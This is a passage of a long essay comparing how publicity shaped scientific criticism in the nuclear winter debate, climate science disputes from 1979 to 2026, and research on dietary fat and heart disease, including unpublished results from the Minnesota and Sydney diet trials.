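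Martin thought the two sides disagreed about what needed to be proved. Proponents wanted to show that the worst case was possible, while opponents wanted them to firmly establish the most likely outcome. More measurements would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how cautious to be when billions of lives are at stake.

Martin criticised a companion paper in *Science* by the biologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others, which raised the possibility of human extinction. He pointed out that this possibility appeared only in the summary and conclusion, and that the paper did not explain how everyone would die. His counterexample was Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and many sheep.

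### Attacks on people

Sagan's fame made him an easy target. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley Jr. called him arrogant, and Teller called him a "propagandizer". Some of the hostility came from supporters of President Reagan's planned missile defences, including the founders of the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank. Smithsonian magazine reports that Sagan had contributed relatively little to the paper's science, so attacks on him were even less relevant to whether the paper was right.

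The most bitter exchange began in 1986, when Russell Seitz, then at Harvard, published an article in *The National Interest* and a version of it in *The Wall Street Journal*. Seitz raised technical objections but also argued that sympathy with the peace movement had shaped the whole hypothesis. He quoted eminent physicists dismissing it. When Martin wrote to them, Jonathan Katz confirmed his quotation, Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said the words Seitz attributed to him, and Richard Feynman could not remember whether he had said his. Victor Weisskopf thought he might have called the science "unreliable", but not "terrible".

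The original team defended its peer review and pointed to other studies that supported its work, but also attacked Seitz. Turco called him a stock investment consultant who had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that Seitz had never held such a job and had been the main author of peer-reviewed work.

Both sides had argued about physics when they wrote for scientists. Seitz had used smoke from a Siberian fire to criticise the hypothesis in *Nature*, and Turco's team had answered technical critics in *Nature* and *Science*. Both sides became much more personal in political magazines and newspapers. That supports the view that a public audience lowers the quality of criticism, but journal editors may simply have removed personal remarks.

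Seitz kept up both kinds of criticism for decades. In *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), he repeated his accusation of politics and his scientific objections that the original one-dimensional model used too high an estimate of smoke and that three-dimensional models had greatly reduced the predicted cooling.

### The comparison with ozone

Martin contrasts nuclear winter with an earlier warning. In the 1970s, researchers realised that large nuclear explosions would create nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, where these gases destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences published a study in 1975. The scientists involved ran no large media campaign, and newspapers paid little attention.

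The warning became famous only when the journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The New Yorker*, and then in his 1982 book *The Fate of the Earth*, that ozone loss could make humanity extinct. By then, Martin says, the basis for predicting massive losses had largely disappeared. Armies had replaced many very large bombs with smaller ones, whose fireballs carry less nitrogen oxide to the ozone layer. In 1982 Crutzen and Birks modelled a war fought mostly with newer weapons and found no significant ozone loss. This check got little publicity, but while working on it they thought of the smoke, which led to a new warning.

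This is weaker evidence than it seems that specialists can correct a warning without publicity. The main change was in the weapons, and no critic had to find a mistake in the original chemistry. Specialists had not settled the matter either. In August 1983, Tarter and colleagues still predicted a 30 to 35% loss of ozone across the Northern Hemisphere, because the war they assumed included 4,700 megatons from explosions of half a megaton or more. They also found the 1975 calculations consistent with their own. The size of the loss depended on which weapons each side would use, which atmospheric models could not determine.

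The ozone case is better evidence about whether criticism gets taken up. Schell reached a huge audience with a figure that some specialists had begun to doubt, but their doubts did not reach that audience, just as most critical letters in journals do not reach the people who heard the original claim.

### What the publicity bought and cost

Research on nuclear winter was under way before the *Parade* article, so that work was not a result of the publicity. Crutzen and Birks's paper had prompted a congressional hearing in September 1982, and both Livermore and the National Academy of Sciences were studying the effects of smoke.

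The publicity probably brought more money and researchers. Congress held further hearings in 1984 and 1985 and ordered the Defense Department to review the science. The government set up a research programme across several agencies, and the Defense Nuclear Agency funded some of Thompson's modelling. Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive studies over about eight years, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, Germany and Australia. Some of this would have happened anyway, since fear of nuclear war was already high.

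Sagan's fame may also have protected the original research. According to Smithsonian magazine, the director of the NASA centre where three of the authors worked was afraid of angering the Reagan administration, and dropped his objections only after Sagan intervened.

Publications on nuclear winter had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, according to a count by Scouras and colleagues. They attribute the loss of interest mainly to the end of the Cold War, but the Soviet Union didn't collapse until four years later. They also blame impractical policy proposals and the mixing of science with politics, which fit the timing better.

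Policy hardly changed. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, the Defense Department's report to Congress (Weinberger, 1985), treated the possible climatic effects as one more reason to prevent war through the existing policy of deterrence. Opponents of nuclear weapons drew the opposite conclusion from the same research.

The clearest harm from the publicity was that it made ordinary scientific revision politically awkward. Sagan had tied an early estimate of the cooling to demands for deep arms cuts, so a smaller estimate looked like an argument against those cuts. The nuclear "autumn" that Thompson and Schneider predicted would still have been a disaster, but they had to explain repeatedly that they had not refuted the hypothesis. On balance, the publicity probably led to more serious research, but it also made the results harder for outsiders to interpret.

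### The quieter dispute since 2007

Research resumed in 2007 with studies of a possible war between India and Pakistan. These studies attracted far less political attention than the work of the 1980s, and Congress held no hearings on them. The dispute over them was mostly about physics.

In 2014 a team including Owen Toon and Alan Robock, an atmospheric scientist, calculated that such a war would cool the Earth's surface by about 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C at the peak. In 2018 a team from Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, modeled the same war with the same climate model but simulated the fires in detail. In its simulations much less soot reached the upper atmosphere, and the team concluded, "None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter effect."

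Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated fire was not typical of fires in densely populated Indian and Pakistani cities. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much fuel the cities contain and whether a firestorm would form, drawing winds inwards and driving smoke high into the air. Partly because of this dispute, Livermore then ran its own study, which found a stronger effect on the climate than Los Alamos had, but a shorter one than the 2014 team had predicted.

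This exchange shows that opponents can produce good criticism without much publicity. But they had much better computers than researchers in the 1980s, and they could build on four decades of earlier work, some of it funded partly because of the original publicity.

The political division has persisted despite less publicity. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that university and civilian government scientists have generally predicted severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have generally disputed them. Ross, a historian, points out that the laboratories benefit from policies that nuclear winter would undermine. He also complains that the laboratories do not work with civilian researchers, who learn about the laboratories' projects from conference talks and publications. The lack of cooperation matters more for the science than the laboratories'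 interests do, because the dispute over fuel and fires is well suited to an adversarial collaboration.

Livermore fits Ross's pattern poorly, because knowing where the scientists worked would not have been enough to predict the results of either of its studies. Its 1983 report broadly supported the hypothesis while Teller, the lab's most famous scientist, was looking for ways to weaken it. Its recent study reached a conclusion between those of the two sides.

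In June 2025 a committee of the US National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, which Congress had ordered. The committee considered four cases, from a single explosion to a large exchange. According to Ross, it found broad agreement that the Earth would cool substantially if large amounts of soot reached the upper atmosphere. Studies disagreed about whether that much soot would get there, and the committee mostly avoided saying which were more credible. It concluded that the uncertainties were still too large to say how severe the effects would be.

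A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Grego (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New UN Study*, described a plan for an independent 21-member panel to carry out the first UN study of the subject in more than 30 years. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for the plan, and the United States abstained.

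## Global warming before and after 1988

Carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the Earth gives off, which warms the surface. By the late 1970s few scientists doubted this, but they disagreed about how large the warming would be. The disagreement reached the front pages in the summer of 1988, when James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, told a Senate committee that the warming had begun. Specialists had already argued in print over one serious challenge.

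### The dispute of 1979 to 1982

In July 1979 a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. Its report to the US National Research Council warned that the oceans would delay the warming, so governments that waited to see it might act too late.

Two studies based on measurements instead of climate models put the figure at about a twelfth of that. Reginald Newell and T. G. Dopplick calculated a warming of 0.25 °C for tropical oceans in a paper published a month before Charney's group met. Sherwood Idso, of a government water laboratory in Arizona, published an estimate of 0.26 °C in March 1980. A second panel met three times in 1981 and answered both studies point by point in the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1982). *Physics Today* described the two studies in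 October 1982.

Idso had compared changes in the radiation reaching the ground with changes in temperature, for example when the desert air became more humid. He calculated the temperature change per unit of radiation and multiplied it by the extra radiation from doubled carbon dioxide to estimate the warming. The panel replied that the result depends on which measurements one chooses. Between noon and mid-afternoon the sunlight weakens while the ground goes on warming, so the same method could give a negative answer. Changes over days or seasons are also too short for the oceans to respond fully, which makes his estimate too small.

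Newell and Dopplick had underestimated how much the sea would warm because they held the temperature and humidity of the air fixed. The sea loses heat faster when the difference between it and the air is greater, so in their calculation a slight warming was enough to shed the extra heat. But the air warms and moistens too, so the difference hardly grows and the sea has to warm much more. The panel put the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide at about 4 watts per square metre. In most models, that heating produced 1 °C of warming if the air's moisture stayed the same, and 2 °C if warmer air held more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas. Changes in ice and cloud could add more.

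Both sides offered rigorous criticism, and the exchange took about three years. Richard Somerville, a climate scientist who was not on the panel, told Physics Today that the exchange was "good scientific progress" because the dissenters had forced their colleagues to examine basic assumptions. But uptake was poor. The panel kept the 1979 estimate, and the dissenters read its draft and remained unconvinced. The dissenters had some reason to feel that their opponents were judging them, since Hansen and the modeller Syukuro Manabe both sat on the panel.

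The dispute was already public before 1988. The panel's preface credits "vigorous national and international public attention" with speeding up research, and an early newspaper account on Grist presents a paper by Hansen's team partly as a reply to Idso. Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* dates "climate science as we know it" to Hansen's 1988 testimony. Publicity jumped that year but had begun earlier, so the before-and-after comparison is less clean than it looks.

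### What Hansen told the Senate

Hansen addressed the committee on 23 June 1988, during a severe drought and on a day of record heat in Washington. In *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988), he concluded that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that one could ascribe the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence", and that the effect was already large enough to make heat waves more likely.

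Hansen's figure of 99% applied only to whether the warming trend was real. The temperature was about 0.4 °C above the 1950–1980 average, and Hansen explains in his draft memoir, *1988* (2021), that this was three times the typical variation from year to year. He put the probability of that much warming occurring by chance at about 1%. Even sympathetic accounts have since treated the 99% as his confidence about the cause of the warming.

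Time credited Hansen with making global warming front-page news "at last". It reported that he said his best-known line, that it was time to "stop waffling so much", at the hearing. Hansen remembers forgetting the line during his testimony and giving it to reporters afterwards. He also recalls that in most stories he was wrongly described as blaming the drought on the greenhouse effect.

### What his colleagues objected to

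Much of the first criticism concerned the drought. Jerome Namias, a respected weather forecaster, insisted that it had nothing to do with the greenhouse effect, and researchers led by Kevin Trenberth traced it to unusual temperatures in the tropical Pacific. In *Global Warming*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1989, Schneider called this an "artificial debate", saying that no qualified scientist had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect.

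Namias had a better case than this suggests. Hansen had told the senators that his model tended to produce extra heat in the Midwest and Southeast, apparently because the Atlantic off the east coast warmed more slowly than the land. He now says that discussing this result was a mistake. Later models that included ocean currents showed that part of the Atlantic warming more than average.

A colleague phoned Hansen from a meeting of the National Academy of Sciences and asked for a written clarification to read out. Hansen refused, partly because he could not honestly write anything that would satisfy Namias. He also worried that attention to even a minor flaw might get into the news and cast doubt on his whole testimony. The prospect of publicity thus discouraged him from acknowledging criticism he thought was partly right.

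Objections to Hansen's confidence peaked in May 1989, at a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, organized around his testimony. Richard Kerr reported on it for *Science* under the headline "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", which All Our Yesterdays' *June 2, 1989* (2022) considers a bad title on a good article. Kerr wrote that Hansen's critics objected to his leaving out the caveats that such uncertain models required, though they did not think he was demonstrably wrong. One scientist told Kerr that in a secret ballot most of those present would say the greenhouse warming was probably there. Another disliked hearing a colleague tell Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

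The dispute involved a real statistical problem. Warm years tend to follow warm years, so temperatures can drift further by chance than if each year were independent, and estimates of natural variation were still poor in 1988. RealClimate's *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) concludes that Hansen was right, because temperatures had been outside the range of natural variation since about 1978. Gavin Schmidt, who wrote the article, runs the institute that Hansen used to run, but he concedes that Hansen was "going out on a little bit of a limb". Hansen's colleagues could fairly ask for more evidence in 1989, even though he turned out to be right.

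Publicity also led to a useful check of the temperature records. Cities hold heat, so a thermometer can show warming unrelated to greenhouse gases if a town has grown around it. Schneider says the angry reaction to the summer's coverage helped bring about a workshop in September 1988, which examined this and other faults in the records. Tom Karl, a government expert on temperature data, and Phil Jones of the Climatic Research Unit in England then compared the main records with a large network of rural American stations.

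They found that Hansen's record overstated the century's warming in the United States by about 0.3 °C, and Jones's by about 0.15 °C. Schneider applied the same corrections to the whole world, where they were probably too large, and still found about 0.5 °C of global warming. Meanwhile, the climatologist Patrick Michaels cited Karl's work in the *Washington Post* to suggest that there might have been no warming "to speak of". Karl thought the bias was far too small to support that. Hansen and Karl later published a joint analysis, which put the American warming at 0.26 °C per century, half the global rate. A specialist's objection thus led to a measurement and a revised figure within about a year, though a newspaper version of it went well beyond the evidence.

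Politics soon drew more attention than the science. Before Hansen testified again in May 1989, the White House budget office inserted sentences into his testimony that called his results unreliable. He told Senator Al Gore and the *New York Times*. He complains that the hearing then became about censorship and that he could not interest anyone in his new findings on floods and storms.

### The Marshall Institute and the companies

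The George C. Marshall Institute, whose founders had opposed the nuclear winter hypothesis, took up global warming soon after the testimony. Robert Jastrow (1992) says in *What Happened to the Greenhouse Effect?* that he, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz (not the Russell Seitz of the nuclear winter dispute) chose it as a technical issue "with a public policy impact". They knew the subject, since Jastrow had introduced Hansen to it and Nierenberg had chaired the National Academy's first major study of the greenhouse problem.

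The institute's 1989 report attributed much of the century's warming to the Sun and predicted that a dimmer Sun would offset some future warming. Others could check that claim, and it failed. Satellites have since recorded no lasting rise in the Sun's output, while the Earth has gone on warming.

Historians have written more about why the three men did this, which is a separate question from whether the Sun was dimming. In *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse* (2008), the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen suggests that they were defending an older idea of science and their own standing as an elite of physicists. Naomi Oreskes and colleagues accused Nierenberg of slanting the Academy's study. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel dispute this, calling the study's conclusions a joint statement of the committee.

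For the oil industry, the link to publicity is direct. In *Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects* (1989), Duane Levine told Exxon's board that scientists had studied the issue intensively for more than a decade before it "leaped to the front page". Levine did not believe the science had yet shown that an enhanced greenhouse effect existed, a view close to that of many of Hansen's colleagues in February 1989. The researcher Geoffrey Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon privately called Hansen's testimony a "critical event". Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that the company's advertisements in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004 overwhelmingly expressed doubt about climate change, while papers by its own scientists mostly did not.

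Companies and think tanks did much of their arguing outside the journals. Demeritt (2006) describes them spending millions on editorials and advertising that bypassed peer review. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group, accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of "scientific cleansing". According to Physics Today, the coalition had compared the draft and published versions of a chapter on the human influence on climate and listed passages that had been deleted. Anyone could check the deletions, but the coalition also attacked the motives behind them, charging that they were meant to hide doubts. The chapter's authors replied that they had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments.

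In 1998, Michaels made a specific but misleading criticism of Hansen's forecast, telling Congress that it had been wrong by 300% over ten years. Hansen had published three scenarios, and RealClimate shows that Michaels's graph left out the lower two. The forecast could fairly be criticized because its middle scenario predicted 0.28 °C of warming per decade, while the observed rate from 1984 to 2017 was about 0.2 °C. Most of the gap arose because the scenario assumed too much of some greenhouse gases, especially the refrigerant gases that a treaty later restricted.

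Some critics wrote for both scientists and the public. In 1982 Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at MIT, published a model that became about 35% less sensitive to carbon dioxide when he changed how it treated rising moist air. The National Research Council's panel thought the effect on the global total would be small but asked for more study. In *Global Warming*, an article for the Cato Institute's magazine, Lindzen (1992) found "no substantive basis for the warming scenarios being popularly described". He also kept publishing technical objections.

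Meadows (1989) observed that the greenhouse effect was sure to become politicized once it was popularized. Donella Meadows had helped write *The Limits to Growth*, a warning about finite resources. According to Hansen's memoir, President Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, feared a climate treaty because he expected opponents of economic growth to exploit it. Meadows (1990) found that the existence of the greenhouse effect had since become a political question in the United States.

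### The satellite record

In 1990 Roy Spencer of NASA and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville published a record of global temperature in *Science*. They built it from measurements of microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, which instruments on weather satellites had been taking since late 1978. The first ten years showed no obvious trend, and for much of the 1990s the record showed slight cooling while thermometers on the ground showed warming. If the record was right, either the thermometers or the climate models had a serious fault.

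Other specialists tested it by checking the satellites. Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed in 1998 that the satellites were slowly losing height, which changed their angle of view and created a false cooling. Correcting for that alone raised the trend for 1979 to 1995 from −0.05 to +0.07 °C per decade. The satellites also drift, which changes the time of day they pass over each place, and in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found a mistake in how Spencer and Christy allowed for this. Spencer and Christy accepted the correction, which raised their trend from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade.

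The whole process took 15 years. In 2006 a federal report co-written by Christy concluded that the satellite and surface records no longer conflicted globally, though a discrepancy remained in the tropics. At least one prominent sceptic, Russell Seitz, changed his mind. He had relied on the 1990 paper in his own attack on climate warnings, and wrote on VVattsUpWithThat's *Climate Wars* (2014) that the correction, which he wrongly called a retraction, "compelled" him to.

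These critics were already satellite specialists, and the instruments existed for weather forecasting, so neither was a result of publicity. Publicity may have led to some of the funding, because government spending on climate research grew after 1988 and helped pay for rival analyses of the same data.

### The hockey stick

Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes used tree rings, ice cores and similar evidence to estimate temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere before thermometers. Their graph, which by 1999 covered a thousand years, was fairly flat until a sharp rise in the twentieth century, like a hockey stick lying on its back. The IPCC displayed it prominently in 2001.

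Stephen McIntyre, a retired Canadian mining consultant, became interested when his government used the graph in a leaflet to promote the Kyoto climate treaty. He asked Mann for the data and published critiques in 2003 and 2005 with the economist Ross McKitrick. Their main objection was to a step that reduced many tree-ring series to a few common patterns. Analysts normally measure each series against its own long-term average. Mann's team used each series' twentieth-century average instead, which gives extra weight to any series whose values in that century differ from its earlier ones. McIntyre and McKitrick showed that the same step often produced hockey sticks from random data with long drifts.

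Representative Joe Barton, a Republican, demanded information on the three scientists' data and funding in 2005. Sherwood Boehlert, another Republican, thought this intimidating and asked the National Academies for a review instead. The National Research Council's committee reported in June 2006, about three years after the first critique. It agreed that the method was biased and that researchers should not use it, but found that the bias had little effect on the final graph. The committee had high confidence that the late twentieth century was the warmest period in 400 years. It called the same claim about the full thousand years only "plausible", and had even less confidence in statements about single years or decades.

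Later reconstructions used better methods and more data, and most still show recent warming standing out. Publicity clearly attracted this critic, who had no background in climate science and was unlikely to have found the graph in *Nature*. It also led to the review. This is the best evidence in the climate dispute that a wider audience includes people who can find mistakes specialists missed, though the mistake mattered less than the critics thought.

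### The weather stations

The suspicion of bad thermometers returned in 2007, when Anthony Watts, a former television weather presenter, asked readers of his blog to photograph American weather stations. Volunteers eventually surveyed more than 1,000 of the 1,221 stations in the main network and found many beside car parks, buildings and air conditioners. The photographs were new data that professionals had not collected.

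In 2010, government scientists compared the well-placed stations with the badly placed ones and found no sign that bad placement had inflated the recorded warming. Watts himself co-wrote a 2011 study that reached a similar result for average temperatures. Poor sites overstated the warming in daily minimum temperatures and understated it in daily maximums, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

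Richard Muller, a physicist at Berkeley who thought some of the sceptics' complaints were reasonable, set up a larger test. His Berkeley Earth project combined records from more than 36,000 stations, used a new method for joining broken records, and compared rural sites with the rest. A foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who also funded opponents of climate policy, gave the project $150,000. Watts wrote beforehand that he would accept the result even if it proved him wrong. In October 2011, four years after Watts began his survey, the project reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9 °C since the 1950s, much as earlier groups had found. Watts objected to the period it covered and to its release before peer review. Muller, however, announced the next year that humans were causing almost all of the warming.

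In this case, publicity brought both the critic and the money. But Karl and Jones had answered much the same question in 1989 using data from fewer stations, so the second answer mainly added precision.

### How good the rest of the criticism was

These three objections are famous because they were worth testing. In *Learning from mistakes in climate research* (2016), Benestad, Nuccitelli and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 38 papers that rejected the mainstream account of human-caused warming, using software that they made public. They found mistakes in all 38. Many papers left out relevant data or fitted curves to temperatures without a plausible physical cause. In one, the researchers matched 4,000 years of Greenland's climate to natural cycles but set aside older data they had that did not fit.

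The team chose papers that had been prominent in public argument and did not test a matching set of mainstream papers the same way, so we cannot say how much worse these papers were than average. Some of the team's members were also well-known opponents of climate scepticism, but the code is open, and anyone who thinks a verdict is unfair can rerun it.

Weak work can still get plenty of attention. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 prominent contrarians with 386 highly cited climate scientists across about 100,000 media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists. In a smaller set of mainstream outlets the difference was about 1%, so most of the imbalance came from blogs and partisan sites.

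The researchers picked contrarians, including some politicians and businesspeople, from lists of people active in the public debate, but picked scientists by their citations. This selection partly determines the result, since people chosen for being vocal will tend to appear in the media more. The near equality in the mainstream press is more telling, because the scientists had published far more research.

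### Whether attacks make scientists cautious

If public attacks discourage scientists from speaking frankly, publicity could reduce good criticism as well as add bad criticism. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They cite projections that turned out too low, such as the IPCC's early ones for sea level. Hansen similarly complains in his memoir that colleagues punish a scientist for crying wolf but praise one who calls for more research.

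Both accounts put much of the blame on ordinary habits of science, such as restraint and a dislike of emotion, which existed before any public attack. The errors also don't all go in the same direction, since Hansen's middle scenario projected more warming than occurred.

Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) blame the attacks more directly in *Seepage*. Surface warming seemed to slow after 1998, and opponents called this a "pause". Scientists began to write papers about the pause, although the team considered it an ordinary fluctuation. The team suggests that scientists yielded to the opponents because they feared confirming the stereotype that they were alarmists, or because they overestimated how many people shared the opponents' opinion. These are known psychological effects, but the team did not measure them in climate scientists.

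Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues (2016), including Mann, replied in effect that the slowdown was real and worth explaining because it helped researchers understand how the Pacific Ocean stores heat. If so, opponents had pointed scientists towards a useful question. The idea of seepage depends on distinguishing scientists who yield to pressure from those who accept a fair point, and nobody has supplied a way to do that.

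There is better evidence that scientists suffer for criticising their own side. In 2023 the climate scientist Patrick Brown wrote that he had left factors other than climate out of a paper on wildfires because he thought *Nature* preferred a simple story. *Nature*'s editor answered that reviewers had asked about those factors and that Brown's team had argued against including them. Cinema Verde's *A climate scientist criticized his own study* describes a commotion over whether he was a hero or a villain. His complaint was specific and partly wrong, but much of the argument was about his character. This case and Hansen's refusal to correct himself in 1988 suggest that scientists do fear helping opponents, but two anecdotes cannot show how common that fear is.

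### The Energy Department's review of 2025

In late July 2025 the US Department of Energy released *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*, written by Christy, Spencer, McKitrick, the climatologist Judith Curry and the physicist Steven Koonin. Christy, Spencer and McKitrick had raised objections that other researchers had tested years before. *The Department of Energy Borrows a page from Bobby Kennedy Jr*, in the hostile newsletter The Capacity to Resist, reports that Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute convened the five. The review argued that carbon dioxide does less economic damage than commonly believed and that models exaggerate future warming. The day it was released, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw the agency's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. That finding was the legal basis for limits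 on emissions from cars.

More than 85 scientists, organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, replied within about five weeks with over 400 pages. They went through the review chapter by chapter and listed studies that it had misquoted, left out or used selectively. Few disputes in the field have produced so much specific, checkable criticism so quickly, and volunteers wrote nearly all of it. In September the National Academies published their own assessment, in which they concluded that the evidence for the 2009 finding had grown stronger since it was made.

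The five authors did not have to answer in their official role, because Energy Secretary Chris Wright dissolved the panel in early September, after two advocacy groups sued over how the department had set it up. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The Environmental Protection Agency still withdrew the endangerment finding in February. It argued that Congress had never given it the power to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and it no longer relied on the review's science.

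## Dietary fat and heart disease

Researchers can test the claim that saturated fat causes heart disease by feeding people different diets and counting the heart attacks. Several groups did so in the 1960s. Two of the trials went against the claim, and their investigators left important results unpublished for decades. Meanwhile, the claim became the basis for official dietary advice in the United States.

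### The links in the hypothesis

Butter, beef fat, lard and coconut oil are rich in saturated fat. According to the diet-heart hypothesis, eating saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, the cholesterol builds up in artery walls, and the narrowed arteries cause heart attacks. If so, people who replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, the main kind in corn and soybean oil, should have fewer heart attacks.

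The evidence that diet changes cholesterol is very good. By the 1960s the American physiologist Ancel Keys could predict the change, in milligrams per decilitre of blood, as 1.3 × (2ΔS − ΔP), where ΔS and ΔP are the changes in the percentage of calories from saturated and polyunsaturated fat. If saturated fat falls from 18% to 9% and polyunsaturated fat rises from 4% to 14%, the formula gives 1.3 × (−18 − 10), a large drop of about 36 from a typical level of around 210.

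The evidence that cholesterol causes heart disease is also strong, at least for cholesterol carried by low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles. People born with genes that raise LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, and drugs that lower it reduce the risk.

Most of the serious disagreement has been about whether a change of diet will prevent heart attacks. Lowering cholesterol this way would not necessarily do so, because people who give up butter have to eat something else, and both sugar and vegetable oil have other effects on the body besides changing cholesterol.

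### Early criticism of Keys

In 1953 Keys published a graph of six countries in which deaths from heart disease rose steeply with the share of fat in the national diet. Jacob Yerushalmy, a biostatistician at Berkeley, and Herman Hilleboe, New York State's health commissioner, answered him in a medical journal in 1957. They pointed out that data existed for 22 countries and that Keys had not explained why he chose six. With all 22, the relationship was much weaker. Countries that ate more fat also had fewer deaths from other causes, a sign that fat consumption partly reflected wealth.

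Minger (2011) points out in *The Truth About Ancel Keys* that the link between fat and heart disease remained statistically significant across the 22 countries, but that the link with animal protein was even stronger. Annand, writing in a British journal for general practitioners, also found that deaths were more closely correlated with animal protein than with total fat.

Specialists made this rigorous criticism before most of the public had heard of the hypothesis. According to Minger, other scientists at a World Health Organization meeting had already mocked the theory as weak.

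Keys then collected better data. His Seven Countries Study, which began in 1958, followed nearly 13,000 men in 16 groups. Average saturated fat intake ranged from 3% of calories in Japan to 22% in eastern Finland. The study's *Cross-cultural associations* gives a correlation of 0.92 between intake and deaths from heart disease over 50 years. But that correlation is based on averages for 16 groups, which differed in much besides fat. *The diet and 15-year death rate in the seven countries study*, a 1986 paper from the project, stated that it was not claiming cause and effect.

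Popular critics often accuse Keys of picking these seven countries out of 22. They confuse the Seven Countries Study with his earlier work, which Yerushalmy and Hilleboe criticized before the study began.

### From magazine cover to government advice

In 1957 a committee of the American Heart Association thought the evidence too weak to justify drastic changes in the public's diet. In 1961 a new committee, which included Keys, recommended that people at high risk eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* notes that no randomised trial had yet tested this advice in people who already had heart disease. *Time* put Keys on its cover in January 1961. Specialists were still arguing during the 1960s, when Americans were buying "heart-healthy" cookbooks.

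In January 1977 a Senate committee under George McGovern issued *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which advised the whole population to limit fat to 30% of calories and saturated fat to 10%. The biochemist Robert Olson asked the committee to wait for more research. McGovern replied that senators, unlike scientists, could not wait for every last shred of evidence. The committee did yield to meat producers, dropping the advice to eat less meat from a revised edition at the end of the year.

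The National Academy of Sciences dissented in May 1980, three months after the government published its first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. In *Toward Healthful Diets*, its Food and Nutrition Board concluded that healthy people did not need to restrict cholesterol, and needed to cut fat only if they were overweight. It argued that trials had not clearly shown that changing the diet prevented heart disease, an objection anyone could check against the published trials.

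Much of the public response was about the board's members, several of whom, including Olson, had been paid consultants to the food industry. Reporters were right to disclose those ties, but these critics cited them instead of making an argument, as many replies to the *BMJ*'s passive-smoking paper did with its funding.

The board could have made a stronger case with the full results of the largest trial of such a diet, which had ended seven years earlier.

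### Two trials and their missing results

The Minnesota Coronary Experiment ran from 1968 to 1973 in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home. Ivan Frantz led it, with Keys as co-leader. About half the patients ate meals in which corn oil replaced much of the animal fat, even in the milk, cheese and minced beef. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was eating which diet.

The Sydney Diet Heart Study ran from 1966 to 1973 and enrolled men who had recently had a heart attack or severe angina. The researchers gave 221 of them safflower oil and safflower margarine to use in place of other fats, and gave the other 237 no dietary instructions. Both products are rich in linoleic acid, the most common polyunsaturated fat.

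Decades later, a team at the US National Institutes of Health recovered data from old magnetic tapes and paper files. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues reanalysed the Sydney trial in *Use of dietary linoleic acid for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (2013) and the Minnesota trial in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (2016).

| | Sydney | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
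| Participants | 458 men aged 30–59 | 9,423 men and women aged 20–97 |
| Typical follow-up | 39 months | A little over a year |
| Fall in cholesterol, oil group and control group | 13.3% and 5.5% | 13.8% and 1.0%, among those who stayed at least a year |
| Main result, oil group and control group | 17.6% and 11.8% died | 27.2 and 25.7 heart attacks and sudden deaths per 1,000 people a year |
| Earlier reports | 1978 paper, without heart deaths by group | 1975 abstracts, 1981 thesis, 1989 paper |

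In the Sydney trial, 16.3% of the oil group and 10.1% of the control group died of heart disease. The rate of these deaths was 1.74 times as high in the oil group (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.92), so the true increase could be anywhere from slight to nearly threefold.

The investigators reported the higher overall death rate in 1978 but did not say how many men in each group died of heart disease, so later reviewers who pooled heart deaths from several trials had to leave out the Sydney trial. Yet the percentages imply that heart disease caused about 60 of the 67 deaths, so a careful reader of the 1978 paper could have guessed most of the missing information.

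The Minnesota team presented abstracts in 1975, some of them at an American Heart Association meeting. Steven Broste analysed the deaths in a 1981 master's thesis, which no one cited until 2016. Frantz did not publish the main result, which showed no benefit from the diet, until 1989. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines* points out that Keys was not a co-author.

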